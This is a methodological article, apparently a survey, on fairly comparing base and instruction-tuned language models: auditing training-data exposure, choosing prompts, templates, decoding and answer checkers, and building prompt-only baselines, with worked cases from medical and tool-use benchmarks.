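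The twin scores higher than talkie, but only part of the gap comes from differences in the subjects their training data covers. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor scans probably account for some of the rest. In separate trials, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old pages reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on careful human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple clean-up raised this to 70 percent. Some information from after the cutoff also got into talkie, including facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The tuned version was trained partly on ratings from a modern Claude model, which reintroduced modern habits.

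Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care over tuning. They required every response in TypewriterLM's training data to consist of words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words. The resulting model has a clean training history but limited use, because a task it fails may simply be too hard for it. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its base version scores 43.3 percent, while a modern base model about half its size scores 77.4 percent. A 1913 cutoff also doesn't remove the question-and-answer format, since the researchers took some of their own training dialogues from catechisms.

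Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer no public base versions of their leading closed models. Open families have gaps too, mostly at the larger sizes. Wang and colleagues, who tested whether models can handle expiring links and security tokens, could compare base and tuned versions of Qwen 3.5 at 9 billion parameters but not at 27 or 397 billion. They also report no public base version of Gemma 4. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 has no public base version at 32 billion. Availability changes with every release, so the developer's page is worth checking.

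### Four ways to avoid task exposure

If every available base model has practised the task, the tester can change the training data or change the task.

| Method | Main cost | What it rules out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a cluster of related tasks out of the instruction data | One tuning run per cluster | Practice during instruction tuning | The base model practised the task earlier |
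| Filter the pretraining data and train again | Thousands to millions of dollars in computation | Exposure in the stages that were filtered | Reworded or disguised examples survive |
| Train small models from scratch | Days of work on modest hardware | Any exposure, if the data is fully known | The model is too small to do the task |
| Write a new task | Expert time for writing and checking | Leaked items and practice on this exact task | The parts of the task are familiar |

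The oldest of these designs leaves one type of task out of tuning. In the original FLAN study of 2021, Google researchers sorted datasets into clusters by type of task, such as translation or reading comprehension. To test the model on one cluster, they tuned it on all the others. Any gain on the omitted cluster had to come from something more general than practice on that type of task during tuning.

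The design worked because base models of the time had seen little instruction data. Developers now train base models on the Flan collection itself. When Ettinger and colleagues screened Olmo 3's midtraining data for benchmark text, much of what they found came from existing collections such as Flan, including complete validation and test sets. They removed over 60,000 training examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Even if researchers leave reading comprehension out of the tuning data today, the model may already have been trained on it during midtraining.

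Removing a task from a model's training means filtering the data and retraining from the stage where the task first appeared. Repeating the whole training run is expensive. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and about 47 of those days came before post-training. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) uses less data, comparing models trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, one with no reasoning data and others with 20 percent reasoning data.

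If the exposure happened during midtraining, a tester can start from the checkpoint before it and repeat only the training after that point. One midtraining run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used 512 GPUs for at most a day and a half, which would cost no more than about $37,000 at the same price. The tester also has to repeat the post-training to get a matched pair.

Filters miss some leaked test items. The first version of the Allen Institute's screening tool overlooked copies of one benchmark because of a preprocessing error and mishandled another whose short questions refer to a long passage. Such a tool also leaves in new problems written to imitate a benchmark, like the imitations of MATH problems in Olmo 3's data. *Gaperon* (2025), on a family of French and English models, reports that some quality filters raise the proportion of leaked test items in the data. A plausible reason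 is that exam questions with clear answers look like good educational text.

Training small models from scratch gives the most control per dollar. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) trained 36 models with 1 to 165 million parameters on text in simplified English. Without worked examples, these models did about as well on tests in similarly simple language as models six times their size trained on unrestricted text. An experimenter can add one kind of task to such a corpus, or remove it, and retrain many times. The results may not carry over to a model a thousand times larger.

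Levine and colleagues compared pairs of old and modern models at several sizes on writing Python programs, a task the old models could not have seen in training. The models were given some random Python functions as examples and had 100 attempts at each problem. The old models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly with scale. Their correct programs were all either one line long or small changes to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes text by shifting letters, and an old model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. These results show that the old models could generalise somewhat to a task they had not seen, but that worked examples alone gave them little of the modern models' Python skill.

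Writing a new task takes human time instead of computation. Wang and colleagues wrote 33 tasks as templates in which a random seed changes the details, and ran a reference solution on 330 versions to prove that every one could be solved. Their tasks combine demands in an unusual way, but the models still have to call web services and run standard commands, which coding models practise in large amounts. New questions in a familiar format exclude leaked answers and little else. To exclude the effect of practice on similar questions as well, an evaluator should use a new rule for deciding the answer. For example, the company in the contract example could instead ask which party a clause would favour if prices doubled. Once a task is public, it is new only to models whose training data predates its release.

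### How to audit exposure

The following steps take a few days for an open model. Most of them are impossible for a closed model, so the remaining ones take a few hours.

1. **Identify the checkpoint.** Find the exact base model behind the tuned one and record the file version. Wang and colleagues list a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 among their base models, with a reference to Microsoft's public release. But Microsoft withheld Phi-4's base version, as *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* notes, so they probably tested a post-trained model under the wrong label.

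2. **Read the technical report as well as the model card.** Look for midtraining, annealing, synthetic or rephrased data, and instruction data. Note how the developers chose their sources and which stages they screened for test items.

3. **Search the data for test items.** The Allen Institute's tool takes short runs of words from each document at regular intervals. When one matches a benchmark, the tool checks the neighbouring text and flags the document if enough of it matches too. For some open corpora there is a ready-made index, InfiniGram, that counts how often a phrase occurs. *Gaperon*'s developers queried it with the raw text of MMLU questions. It is best to search for questions, answers and passages separately.

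4. **Search the data for the task's format.** For the contract company, useful phrases would be "which category does this clause belong to" or the four class names in a row. Read a sample of the matches by hand, because many will be irrelevant, and estimate how many real examples there are.

5. **See whether the base model produces the format unprompted.** Give it the beginning of a test item without instructions or worked examples. If a bare contract clause often leads the model to write "Category:" and one of the four classes, it has almost certainly seen this task.

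When a search finds leaked test items, it matters when in training the model saw them. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) added five copies of each test item from two benchmarks to the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. Scores jumped, but by the end of the run the advantage had shrunk and could be close to zero. Ettinger and colleagues had concentrated their screening on midtraining and the long-document stage because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may retain more.

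Leaks do not always raise scores. The Olmo 3 team compared midtraining on the screened data with midtraining on the original data. Without the leaked text, scores fell substantially on some benchmarks, including DROP. On GSM8K, where the search had found the complete test set, the model did better with the screened data, probably because the leaked copies had a different format from the test. A match therefore shows exposure, but its effect on the score needs a separate measurement.

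A positive result from the behavioural test in step 5 is more reliable than a negative one. Kissane and colleagues found that Qwen 1.5's base model handled the markers of Qwen's chat template well, while Gemma 2's base model, given Gemma's markers, mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense. The Qwen result fits what is known about the instruction data in Qwen 1.5. A negative result can mislead. In an experiment with Olmo 3, the model was trained on instruction data with special chat markers and kept writing the markers in its answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to zero because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. The team then replaced the markers with blank lines but kept the instructions. A tester who looked only for chat markers would find none in Olmo 3's base model and might wrongly conclude that it had seen no instructions.

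Running the same test on models whose training data is known helps to interpret the result. For example, the test could be run on Olmo 3's base model, which has seen instructions, and on TypewriterLM, which has not seen modern ones. If both produce the format equally often, they are getting it from the prompt.

If the data is closed, steps 3 and 4 are impossible, and a negative result in step 5 leaves the exposure unknown. A paper should then report it as unknown rather than call the model clean.

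### When no base model exists

As with Phi-4, outsiders cannot measure what post-training added to a model if its base version is not public. Wang and colleagues conclude from the pairs they could test that the ability to handle expiring links correctly comes from post-training. For the largest Qwen 3.5 model, that conclusion is an extrapolation from smaller ones.

Some narrower claims remain possible. Comparing two tuned models that share a base can show what the later round of post-training changed, but not what the first round contributed. Wang and colleagues compare GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in this way, which depends on all three having the same base. An open matched pair can show that instruction tuning can produce a gain of a certain size on the task, but not that it did so in the closed model. Giving all models the same task training also works without a base model, but it only shows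 which model is better after equal practice.

A base model from another family is a bad substitute for a model's own base model. If a closed model scores 80 percent and an unrelated open base model scores 50, the 30-point gap combines the effects of differences in size, pretraining data and post-training. The tester can report that the closed model scores 80 percent on this test with this prompt, but someone with access to its earlier checkpoints would have to run the comparison to show where the skill came from.

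## Testing a base model and its tuned partner fairly

Once a tester has a matched pair, they still have to decide how to word the prompt, whether to use a chat template, how many worked examples to include, when to stop the model, how to pick each next token, and how to extract and check the answer. Any of these choices can lower one model's score. The effect is usually visible in the raw outputs, so it helps to read a few dozen from each model before calculating any scores.

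### Choices about the prompt

The contract company could ask, "Which of the four categories does this clause belong to?" This favours the tuned model, because a base model may respond with another question. Writing "Clause:", then the text, then "Category:" instead favours the base model, because a category is the natural continuation. A tuned model can usually complete this pattern too, but it may add an explanation that causes scoring errors. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, a 2025 paper, sometimes uses different wording for the base model, which often needs an instruction presented as context rather than as a command.

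Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, describe an entry to a contest in which models recall facts without looking anything up. They give their base model unfinished sentences to complete, never questions. To get the area of a lake, they list finished sentences about other lakes and end the prompt with "The total area of Vygozero is".

Even a pronoun in the prompt can favour one model over the other. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied how a user's stated opinion pulls a model towards a wrong answer. In their main experiments, the user says "I believe the answer is (B)". A base model has no settled convention that "I" means the user, because models learn that convention in post-training. For the comparison with a base model, the researchers therefore gave both models only the statement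 "The answer is (B)."

Chat templates can cause a base model to fail badly if it has never seen the markers. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, a 2026 paper, describes a base model in which the numbers representing two of the markers are all zero. The model cannot tell where the user's message ends, so it writes out the role labels as ordinary text and repeats them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, also from 2026, reports that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. Other base models work with chat templates, as Qwen 1.5's did with its family's markers, so the tester has to try the template on the particular model.

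The wrong template can also ruin the output of a model that has learned to follow instructions. The diffusion researchers added the weight changes from another model's post-training to their base model and tested the result on 20 IFEval prompts. With one template, 12 answers got stuck in loops and the score was 17.9. With another, one answer looped and the score was 60.8.

Leaving out worked examples tends to favour the tuned model, which can learn the answer format from an instruction. But unbalanced examples can mislead the base model. If six of eight sample clauses are about payment, a base model may answer "payment" too often, which the tester will see in the distribution of its answers. Khalil and Mourad guarded against this by choosing numerical examples from across the range of values. About a third of their examples for questions that may have no answer ended in "none".

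### Stopping the model and choosing its tokens

A base model often answers correctly and then keeps generating text. If it writes a second word problem, an extractor that takes the last number in the text will pick up the answer to the wrong problem. Khalil and Mourad cut every output at the first line break, which works well for one-line answers but would keep only the first line from a tuned model that reasons over several. A rule that stops at the word "Question:" can also cut off a tuned model's answer, since the model may begin its reply by restating the question. Outputs that are empty, end mid-sentence or contain a second question are signs of a bad stopping rule.

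The tester must also decide how to treat missing answers. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 236 open-ended questions about language and literature, then repeated the test with reworded questions. In the second run, the reasoning version of Ministral 3 14B failed to produce a readable answer 35.5 percent of the time. With those failures counted as zero, it scored 19.3 percent, against 27.9 percent for the ordinary tuned version. With the failures excluded, on the 199 questions it answered at least once, it scored 29.8 percent, against 28.3 percent for the ordinary tuned version. The 29.8 percent score is a better measure of the model's skill, although the 19.3 percent score is the relevant one for someone choosing a product.

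Decoding is the method for choosing each next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling picks at random, and a setting called temperature controls how far it favours the likelier tokens. At temperature *T*, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities changes from *r* to

*r*^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.05 raises them to the 20th power before rescaling, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes about a million times as probable. Khalil and Mourad found that temperatures between 0.3 and 1.3 made little difference to their system, but very low ones made its 64 samples nearly identical.

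Variety among a model's answers matters most when the score counts the best of several attempts. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of five has a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of solving it at least once in twenty independent attempts, but only a 20 percent chance if all twenty are copies. Using the same temperature for both models does not guarantee equal variety, because post-training often concentrates probability on fewer answers. A simple check is to count the different answers each model gives per question.

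### Scoring and checking the answer

For multiple-choice tests, the tester must choose between cloze scoring, which leaves the options out of the prompt, and option-letter scoring, which a small base model may not have learned to handle. Cloze scoring can disadvantage a tuned model that has learned to start its replies differently.

OLMES, the testing standard from Gu and colleagues, avoids choosing between formats by scoring each model in both on each task and keeping the higher score. It also fixes the five worked examples and the correction for answer length, so that two laboratories testing the same model should get nearly the same number. Keeping the higher score slightly inflates every model's result, especially when a model's scores are noisy. But using a single format can be much more unfair, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' lead over older ones also depended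 on the format.

OLMES can still underrate the tuned model in a matched pair. Both of its methods read probabilities at a fixed place in the text, and a tuned model in its chat template may not put its answer there, as Qwen3-14B's very low MMLU score showed. Testers should therefore also let tuned models write their answers. If the written answers score much higher than the letters, scoring by letter understated the model's skill.

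Mathematics answers need a checker that recognises equivalent notation. Munjal and colleagues ran two checkers on the same outputs for Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the tuned model's lead in points, with a minus sign where the base model was ahead.

| Matched pair | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 38.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
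| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.2 | 3.6 |

The two Qwen base models lose almost all of their lead when the checker changes, while the smallest Llama model keeps most of its gain from tuning. The choice of checker can also affect conclusions about robustness. On a version of the test with altered problems, the tuned Qwen3-14B's score fell from 78 to 40 percent under the standard checker, which looks like evidence of memorised solutions. Under Math-Verify, it fell from 84 to 68 percent.

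Math-Verify still makes mistakes. In the researchers' hand-checked examples, it rejected a fraction because it was written with a different typesetting command from the one in the answer key, and both checkers rejected "C" where the key had "(C)". A tester can estimate how often this happens by hand-marking about fifty rejected answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote which. If the checker wrongly rejected 20 of the tuned model's answers and 3 of the base model's, part of the gap in their scores comes from notation.

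Rules that match fixed phrases are at least as fragile. In Burnat and Davidson's test of the matched Olmo 3 pair, the two models' answers averaged 433 and 31 tokens, and a rule-based measure of refusal became uninformative. The longer answers had about fourteen times as much text in which a phrase such as "I cannot" could appear, often for reasons unrelated to refusal. When lengths differ this much, a person has to read the answers, or a model has to judge them against a written definition.

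### The same prompt or the best prompt

Testers can give both models an identical prompt, or give each model the prompt that suits it best. The two rules answer different questions.

If both models get the same prompt, any difference in score comes from the weights, so the comparison shows how post-training changed the model's response to that prompt. It does not show which model has more skill, because the prompt may suit one of them badly. Giving each model the prompt that works best for it shows how well each can do the task when prompted well. This is closer to what people mean by skill, but the result depends on how hard the tester searched for prompts. If the tester spent ten hours on the base model's prompt and ten minutes on the tuned model's, the scores would differ even if the two models were identical.

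A fair prompt search gives each model the same number of candidate prompts and the same sampling budget, and chooses among the prompts using questions that do not count towards the final score. In a preliminary test, Khalil and Mourad tried several wordings on 100 questions and reported each model's best result on those same questions. They warn that this slightly inflates the scores, and does so more for a model whose results vary a lot between wordings.

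*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, a 2026 paper on tool use, follows the best-prompt rule. It runs base models through a harness, a program that turns the whole exchange into plain text under headings for the user, the assistant and the tool's output. The prompt includes instructions to write tool calls in a marked block and then stop. The tuned models keep each benchmark's normal interface. The harness lowered the tuned models' scores on average, so using it for both groups would have favoured the base models.

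### Three arms instead of two

Many papers compare a base model on plain text with a tuned model in its chat template and report the difference as the effect of post-training. In one such comparison, from *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the tuned Qwen3-1.7B used the word "philosophy" in 34 percent of its answers to questions that invite introspection, while the base model used it in fewer than 9 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the chat template could have caused some of this difference.

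A third condition separates the two effects. The tester runs

1. the base model with a plain-text scaffold, a fixed prompt that includes worked examples;
2. the tuned model with the same scaffold;
3. the tuned model with its chat template.

The difference between the first two is the effect of the new weights when the prompt stays the same. The difference between the last two is the effect of changing the tuned model's prompt. These effects add up to the difference measured in a two-arm comparison.

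Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, used this design on seven matched pairs. Their main task was to read a text and say whether it met some criterion, for example whether a joke ends with a surprise. The scaffold showed six worked examples taken from three mechanical rules that appeared nowhere in the test, so the examples taught the form of the answer and nothing about the criteria. The researchers also gave each model a separate set of questions and calculated an index of general capability. These are the results for four pairs:

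| Matched pair | Base, scaffold | Tuned, scaffold | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.41 | 1.36 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.76 | 2.03 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.57 | 1.61 | 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.78 | 3.00 | 2.55 |

Without the middle column, post-training would appear to have improved the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 0.43 and worsened the 7-billion one by 0.10. With the prompt held fixed, the 14-billion model gained only 0.04 and the 7-billion model gained 0.27. The rest of each difference appeared when the tuned model moved from the scaffold to the chat format.

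However, the scaffold does not measure all models equally well. The tuned 14-billion-parameter model scores lower on it than the tuned 7-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model does better in chat. The 0.04 may therefore understate how much post-training improved the larger model.

Spangher and colleagues checked whether each base model could take the test. All seven put at least 99 percent of their probability on "yes" or "no", so their answers were readable. Readable answers can still be useless, for example if a model gives "yes" every time. The share of criteria with usable answers ranged from 94 percent for the largest Qwen model to 49 percent for Gemma-3-12B. The researchers also included simple rules that a program can verify, such as whether a text is shorter than the median. A model that fails these probably cannot handle the test's format, so its score on harder criteria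 means little.

On the criteria themselves, the tuned models were usually slightly ahead under the shared scaffold. Their average lead in agreement with other models was about 0.035 on criteria where agreement had not levelled off with increasing capability, and 0.008 on criteria where it had. Only the Qwen2.5-32B pair passed all the checks on whether the models could take the test, and in that pair the base model was ahead. The scoring also favours tuned models, because the reference answers are the consensus of other post-trained models. A base model that read a text differently from all of them would lose points even if it was right.

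Chen and colleagues instead gave the Llama-3.1-8B base model and its tuned version prompts with the same wording, but kept the chat template for the tuned one. They measured how much each attention head, a component that moves information from one position in the text to another, contributed to a wrong answer after somebody had stated that answer. Seven of the ten heads that mattered most for registering the stated opinion were the same in both models, so the mechanism already existed before post-training. The strongest of these heads had more than twice as much effect in the tuned model as in the base model. Because the template changed along with the weights, we can't tell from this experiment which of the two caused the increase.

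*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, a 2026 study of the same problem, adds a fourth arm by running the base models inside their partners' chat templates. It measures in logits how firmly a model holds to an answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The tuned Llama 3.1 models were about as firm on plain text as in chat, so their extra firmness came from the weights. This makes it more likely that the amplification Chen and colleagues found in the same family also comes from the weights, though the two studies measure different things. For Mistral, the template raised firmness from 5–8 logits to 14–16.

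The fourth arm is informative only if the base model produces coherent output with the chat template. Otherwise, three arms are enough. When the scaffold contains worked examples and the chat prompt does not, the extra run is better used to test the tuned model with the same examples inside its chat template. Without that run, the last step changes both the template and the examples.

### When the base model scores almost nothing

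Wang and colleagues built ContractBench, a set of 33 tasks in which a model must copy links and tokens exactly and use them before they expire. Every base model scored 0 percent, so the researchers attribute the ability to handle expiring links to post-training. After post-training, Ministral 3 14B scored 28.3 percent and Qwen 3.5 9B scored 56.6 percent.

The zeros show that these base models cannot do the job when used in this way, but not whether they lack the skill of preserving a token or respecting a deadline. A model has to issue a valid tool call, read the result and carry on for several steps before those skills can affect its score. The scoring program reads only the log of requests that reached the server, so a base model that copied a link perfectly but wrote it in the wrong place would get no credit.

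Some tuned models also scored zero. Qwen 2.5's tuned versions did so at every size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so post-training produced no measurable gain in those pairs. The tuned Qwen 3.5 4B model issued valid tool calls but stopped after one or two failed attempts, and all its episodes ended before any rule about expiry or exact copying applied. Its score of zero therefore doesn't measure how well it would have copied a link.

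A harness like the one in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* might not help here. On ACEBench, another test of tool use, that paper's harness left base models' scores largely unchanged compared with serving them in their partners' chat template. A more direct test would skip the earlier steps and give the base model a transcript in which a tool has just returned a long link. The prompt would end where the next request should contain that link, and the tester would check whether the model copies it exactly. If it does, it has at least that part of the skill, but the case for a missing skill is much stronger if it fails even with several worked examples.

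Foster and colleagues report a similar gap on LALA. Human experts gave the Ministral 3 14B base model 2.5 percent of the available marks and its tuned partner 34.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging answers to the reworded questions, gave the two models 7.5 and 27.9 percent. For DeepSeek V3, humans gave the base model 2.7 percent and the tuned model 40.5 percent.

The form of the questions may explain the difference for Ministral. Blank answers cannot, because full marks on all 22 questions the base model left blank in the human-marked run would have raised its score to only about 12 percent. In one item, the model must analyse the sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous". A linguist would recognise this as a request to discuss word endings and grammar in invented words, but a base model may just write the next exam question. The researchers gave no worked examples, and both the prompts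 and the limits on output length differed between base and tuned models.

The marking scheme widens the gap further, because it rewards explanations that cover the points in an expert's ideal answer. Foster and colleagues note that earlier research found models recognise grammatical distinctions more reliably than they answer explicit questions about them. LALA measures how well models explain the distinctions, and the base models are clearly worse at this, but their scores are poor evidence of whether they can recognise the distinctions.

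Two small additions would help settle this. The tester could put three expert questions with full answers in the prompt, to show the base model what kind of text should follow. The tester could also test the same knowledge without asking for an explanation. In one item, a speaker offers to tell a long backstory and is told "Drop the lore man", which could mean either "tell me" or "leave it out". The tester could compare the probabilities the model assigns to three possible next lines, where one fits the first reading, one fits the second and one fits neither. A base model that strongly prefers both of the first two lines to the third can detect the ambiguity, even if it would not write an explanation of it.

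### Base models ahead on factual recall

Khalil and Mourad found the opposite in their contest. Each question gives a subject and a relation, such as a company and the stock exchanges that list it, and the model must list every correct answer, or give an empty list if there are none. The score is F1, which is twice the number of correct answers the model lists, divided by the combined length of its list and the reference list. The Gemma 3 27B base model scored 0.684 and its tuned partner scored 0.568.

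These figures come from two different systems. For the base model, the researchers wrote an unfinished sentence for each relation, added 4 to 12 examples, drew 64 to 256 samples per question and kept the answers that recurred often enough. They used training questions to set the threshold for how often was enough. They also built extra checks for two relations. For one of these, they established whether a person was dead before asking where that person died.

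They also worked to get good results from the tuned model. Its chat prompt contained a definition of the relation and six examples, and each sample used a different hint on how to approach the question. The system then asked the model to confirm each candidate answer and chose the final list with a statistical model fitted to the training questions. The paper is unclear about how many samples this system drew, because its limitations section gives one per question while its appendix describes many. The number matters because the base model's score rose from 0.622 with 8 samples to 0.660 with 64.

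The researchers then ran the base model's system on both members of four matched pairs, so that only the weights differed. The base model's lead was 0.085 for both Gemma 3 pairs, 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B. The tuned Gemma 3 27B model must have scored about 0.60 on this system, higher than the 0.568 it got with the chat system built for it. The base model's lead over its partner's best known score is therefore 0.085 rather than the original 0.116, and about a quarter of the original lead came from the choice of system.

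The base models led by 0.085 in two pairs and by little or nothing in the other two, which does not support a general claim that instruction tuning harms factual recall. Khalil and Mourad say that the size of the effect depends on the tuning process. In the preliminary test, the Gemma 3 27B base model gave the correct area of a lake or country at least once in 8 to 12 samples for 95 percent of questions, while the tuned model did so for only 69 percent. They conclude, less cautiously, that the tuned model forgot facts. It may instead have become more likely to repeat its most likely answer, in which case it could retain a fact but rarely produce it in so few samples. Drawing several hundred samples at a higher temperature would help to distinguish the two explanations.

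### Base models ahead on word problems

The Llama 3 70B base model's 32.67-point lead over its tuned partner on GSM8K, tested without worked examples, is much less convincing. Munjal and colleagues tabulate eight pairs, all scored by pass@20, and the base model leads in seven.

With that score, their choice of decoding methods gave the base models a large advantage. Each base model greedily continued the twenty most probable first tokens, so its twenty attempts all began differently. Sampling the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05 made most of their twenty attempts nearly the same, so they effectively had little more than one try at each problem.

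Low variety can't be the whole explanation, because some of the tuned models' scores are too low even for a single attempt. The tuned Qwen3-8B model scored 67.93 percent with twenty attempts, but Verma measured 90.37 percent for the same model with one. Tuned models from three developers, ranging from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, all scored between 67 and 70 percent. With eight worked examples, the same models scored between 95 and 98 percent. Arithmetic skill is unlikely to be so similar across such different models, or to rise by almost 30 points when examples are added.

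A more likely cause is the answer format. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into a structured record with two named fields, and a program read the answer field. The base models could write freely, and a small language model searched their text for the first final answer. Examples may have shown the tuned models what to put in the answer field. Confirming this requires the stored outputs, and reading the rejected answers for an hour would probably be enough.

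The results on MedCalc, the test of clinical calculations, have a different problem, because some of the scores are suspiciously similar. Without worked examples, the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores, to two decimal places, in six of the seven categories, and their overall scores differ by about two questions out of a thousand. Two models from different developers would almost never agree so closely. The Qwen3-8B base model without examples also has the same scores in every category as the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B base model with one example. Each of the eight base models has exactly the same scores with and without an instruction to think step by step.

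Some of these rows probably contain another run's results. Until the researchers correct or explain them, the MedCalc comparison can't be used as evidence for either side. The same applies to the Llama 3 3B base model's apparent drop from 62 to 46 when given a worked example, because the 62 comes from one of the suspicious rows.

Even if the rows were correct, they would be hard to interpret. The Qwen3-0.6B base model scored 93 percent on diagnosis questions, while the tuned Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 68 percent. The small model scored 5 percent on questions about dates. Many of the diagnosis questions ask for a point total on a short clinical scale, so twenty different guesses can cover most of the possible answers, whereas guessing rarely produces the right date.

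Munjal and colleagues leave testing both models with the same sampling method to future work. The experiment needs four runs per pair, one for each combination of model and decoding method, and one extractor for all the outputs. Reporting the share of single attempts that succeed, alongside pass@20, would show how much of any remaining lead comes from having twenty attempts.

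## Baselines from prompting and from training on format alone

Fine-tuning a model on a task can teach it several things, and a prompt with a few worked examples can supply some of them without training. A team that claims its fine-tuning taught a model a task therefore has to show that the fine-tuned model beats the original model with a good prompt. If it doesn't, the original model could probably do the task already. Fine-tuning may still be worth paying for, because long prompts cost money on every call, but there is no evidence that it added a skill.

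### Building a prompt-only baseline

The untrained model should have access to the same labelled data as the trained one, but only through its prompt. A tester can build the baseline like this:

1. Draw several sets of worked examples at random from the training data, since any one set may be unlucky.
2. Write several prompt formats that ask for the same thing in slightly different ways.
3. Try the combinations of format and examples on a validation set, a group of labelled questions kept apart from both the training data and the final test.
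4. Run the best combination once on the test questions.
5. Give the trained model a prompt search of the same size.

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) used this procedure in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* to compare medical models with the general models they were adapted from. For each model and dataset, they generated ten formats at random, wrote one more by hand and drew ten sets of three examples. They compared the resulting 110 combinations on at most 500 validation questions. At 5 to 15 minutes per combination, a full search would take between 9 and 28 hours.

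The formats differed only in details such as punctuation. For one set of clinical questions, the search selected `**Question**=` as the heading for Clinical-Camel-70B, a medical model, and `### Question:` for Llama 2 70B, the general model it was built on. When each model used its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel won none of 11 comparisons on medical exams and lost 4. When both used Clinical-Camel's best prompt, Clinical-Camel won 6 and lost none.

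Nine of the 13 exam datasets had only 11 to 33 validation questions, far too few to find the best of 110 prompts. The search also gave the general models a small advantage. If a medical model came with a recommended format, the researchers kept that format and searched only over examples, so the model had 10 candidates while its general counterpart could have 110.

### Medical models against their parents

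Jeong and colleagues call each general model a "base model", but five of the ten were already instruction-tuned, so "parent" is clearer. The medical versions were trained further on medical text, mostly research articles, and some were also trained on conversations and exam questions. A shorter first version of the work, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), covered seven of the ten medical models and reached the same conclusion.

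A difference counted as a win or a loss only if it was statistically significant; otherwise it was a tie. The test questions were redrawn at random 10,000 times, and a difference was significant if the middle 95 percent of the resulting differences excluded zero. The table gives the medical models' results in percent. "Letters only" means that the scoring program considered only the answer letters. In the other rows, the models wrote freely.

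| Test | Comparisons | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams, no examples | 89 | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Exams, three examples | 89 | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Exams, three examples, letters only | 89 | 11.2 | 74.2 | 14.6 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 30 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Clinical notes, three examples, letters only | 30 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 |

On exams, the medical models lost far more often than they won when they wrote their answers freely. But restricting the answers to letters cut the losses from 34 to 13, so many of the original losses were probably formatting failures. Two 7-billion-parameter models account for 22 of the 34 losses. The medical training may have made these models worse at giving a readable answer without making them worse at medicine. The number of wins hardly changed, so there is little sign of extra medical skill under either scoring method.

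Two models can tie even when one is better. The genetics exam has 100 questions. If one model is right and the other is wrong on 20 of them, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 9 points either way, so a true lead of 5 points would usually count as a tie.

The researchers also ran a less careful comparison. They searched for prompts only for the medical models, used the same prompts for the parent models, and counted any lead as a win. On exams without examples in the prompt, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0 to 74.2 percent. Part of that rise comes from eliminating ties, since two equally good models would then each win about half the time. Even against a 50 percent baseline, 74.2 percent would look like solid evidence for medical training. None of the papers that introduced these models had tested the models' gains for statistical significance, and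 some had not compared the medical model with its parent.

Clinical-Camel's results on clinical notes show why the baseline needs worked examples. The model was built from Llama 2 70B, a true base model, and trained partly on chatbot conversations. Without examples in the prompt, it beat Llama 2 70B on seven of eight datasets and tied on the other. Three examples fit in the prompt for only three of the datasets, and with them Clinical-Camel won on none and lost on two. It must have won on at least two of those three without examples, so its advantage there depended on Llama 2 70B's difficulty with prompts without examples.

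The medical training had some benefit. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the exams' training questions, the medical models won 53.8 percent of the comparisons and lost none, although their average lead was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7 percent of the comparisons after fine-tuning were ties.

### Newer medical models

Later results are more favourable to medical training. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six recent medical models and found gains over their general counterparts on most of its datasets. One of them, Baichuan-M2, had an average win rate of 0.552, compared with 0.500 for its parent, Qwen 2.5 32B. But Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and its parent is not, so the gain could come from reasoning training rather than medical training.

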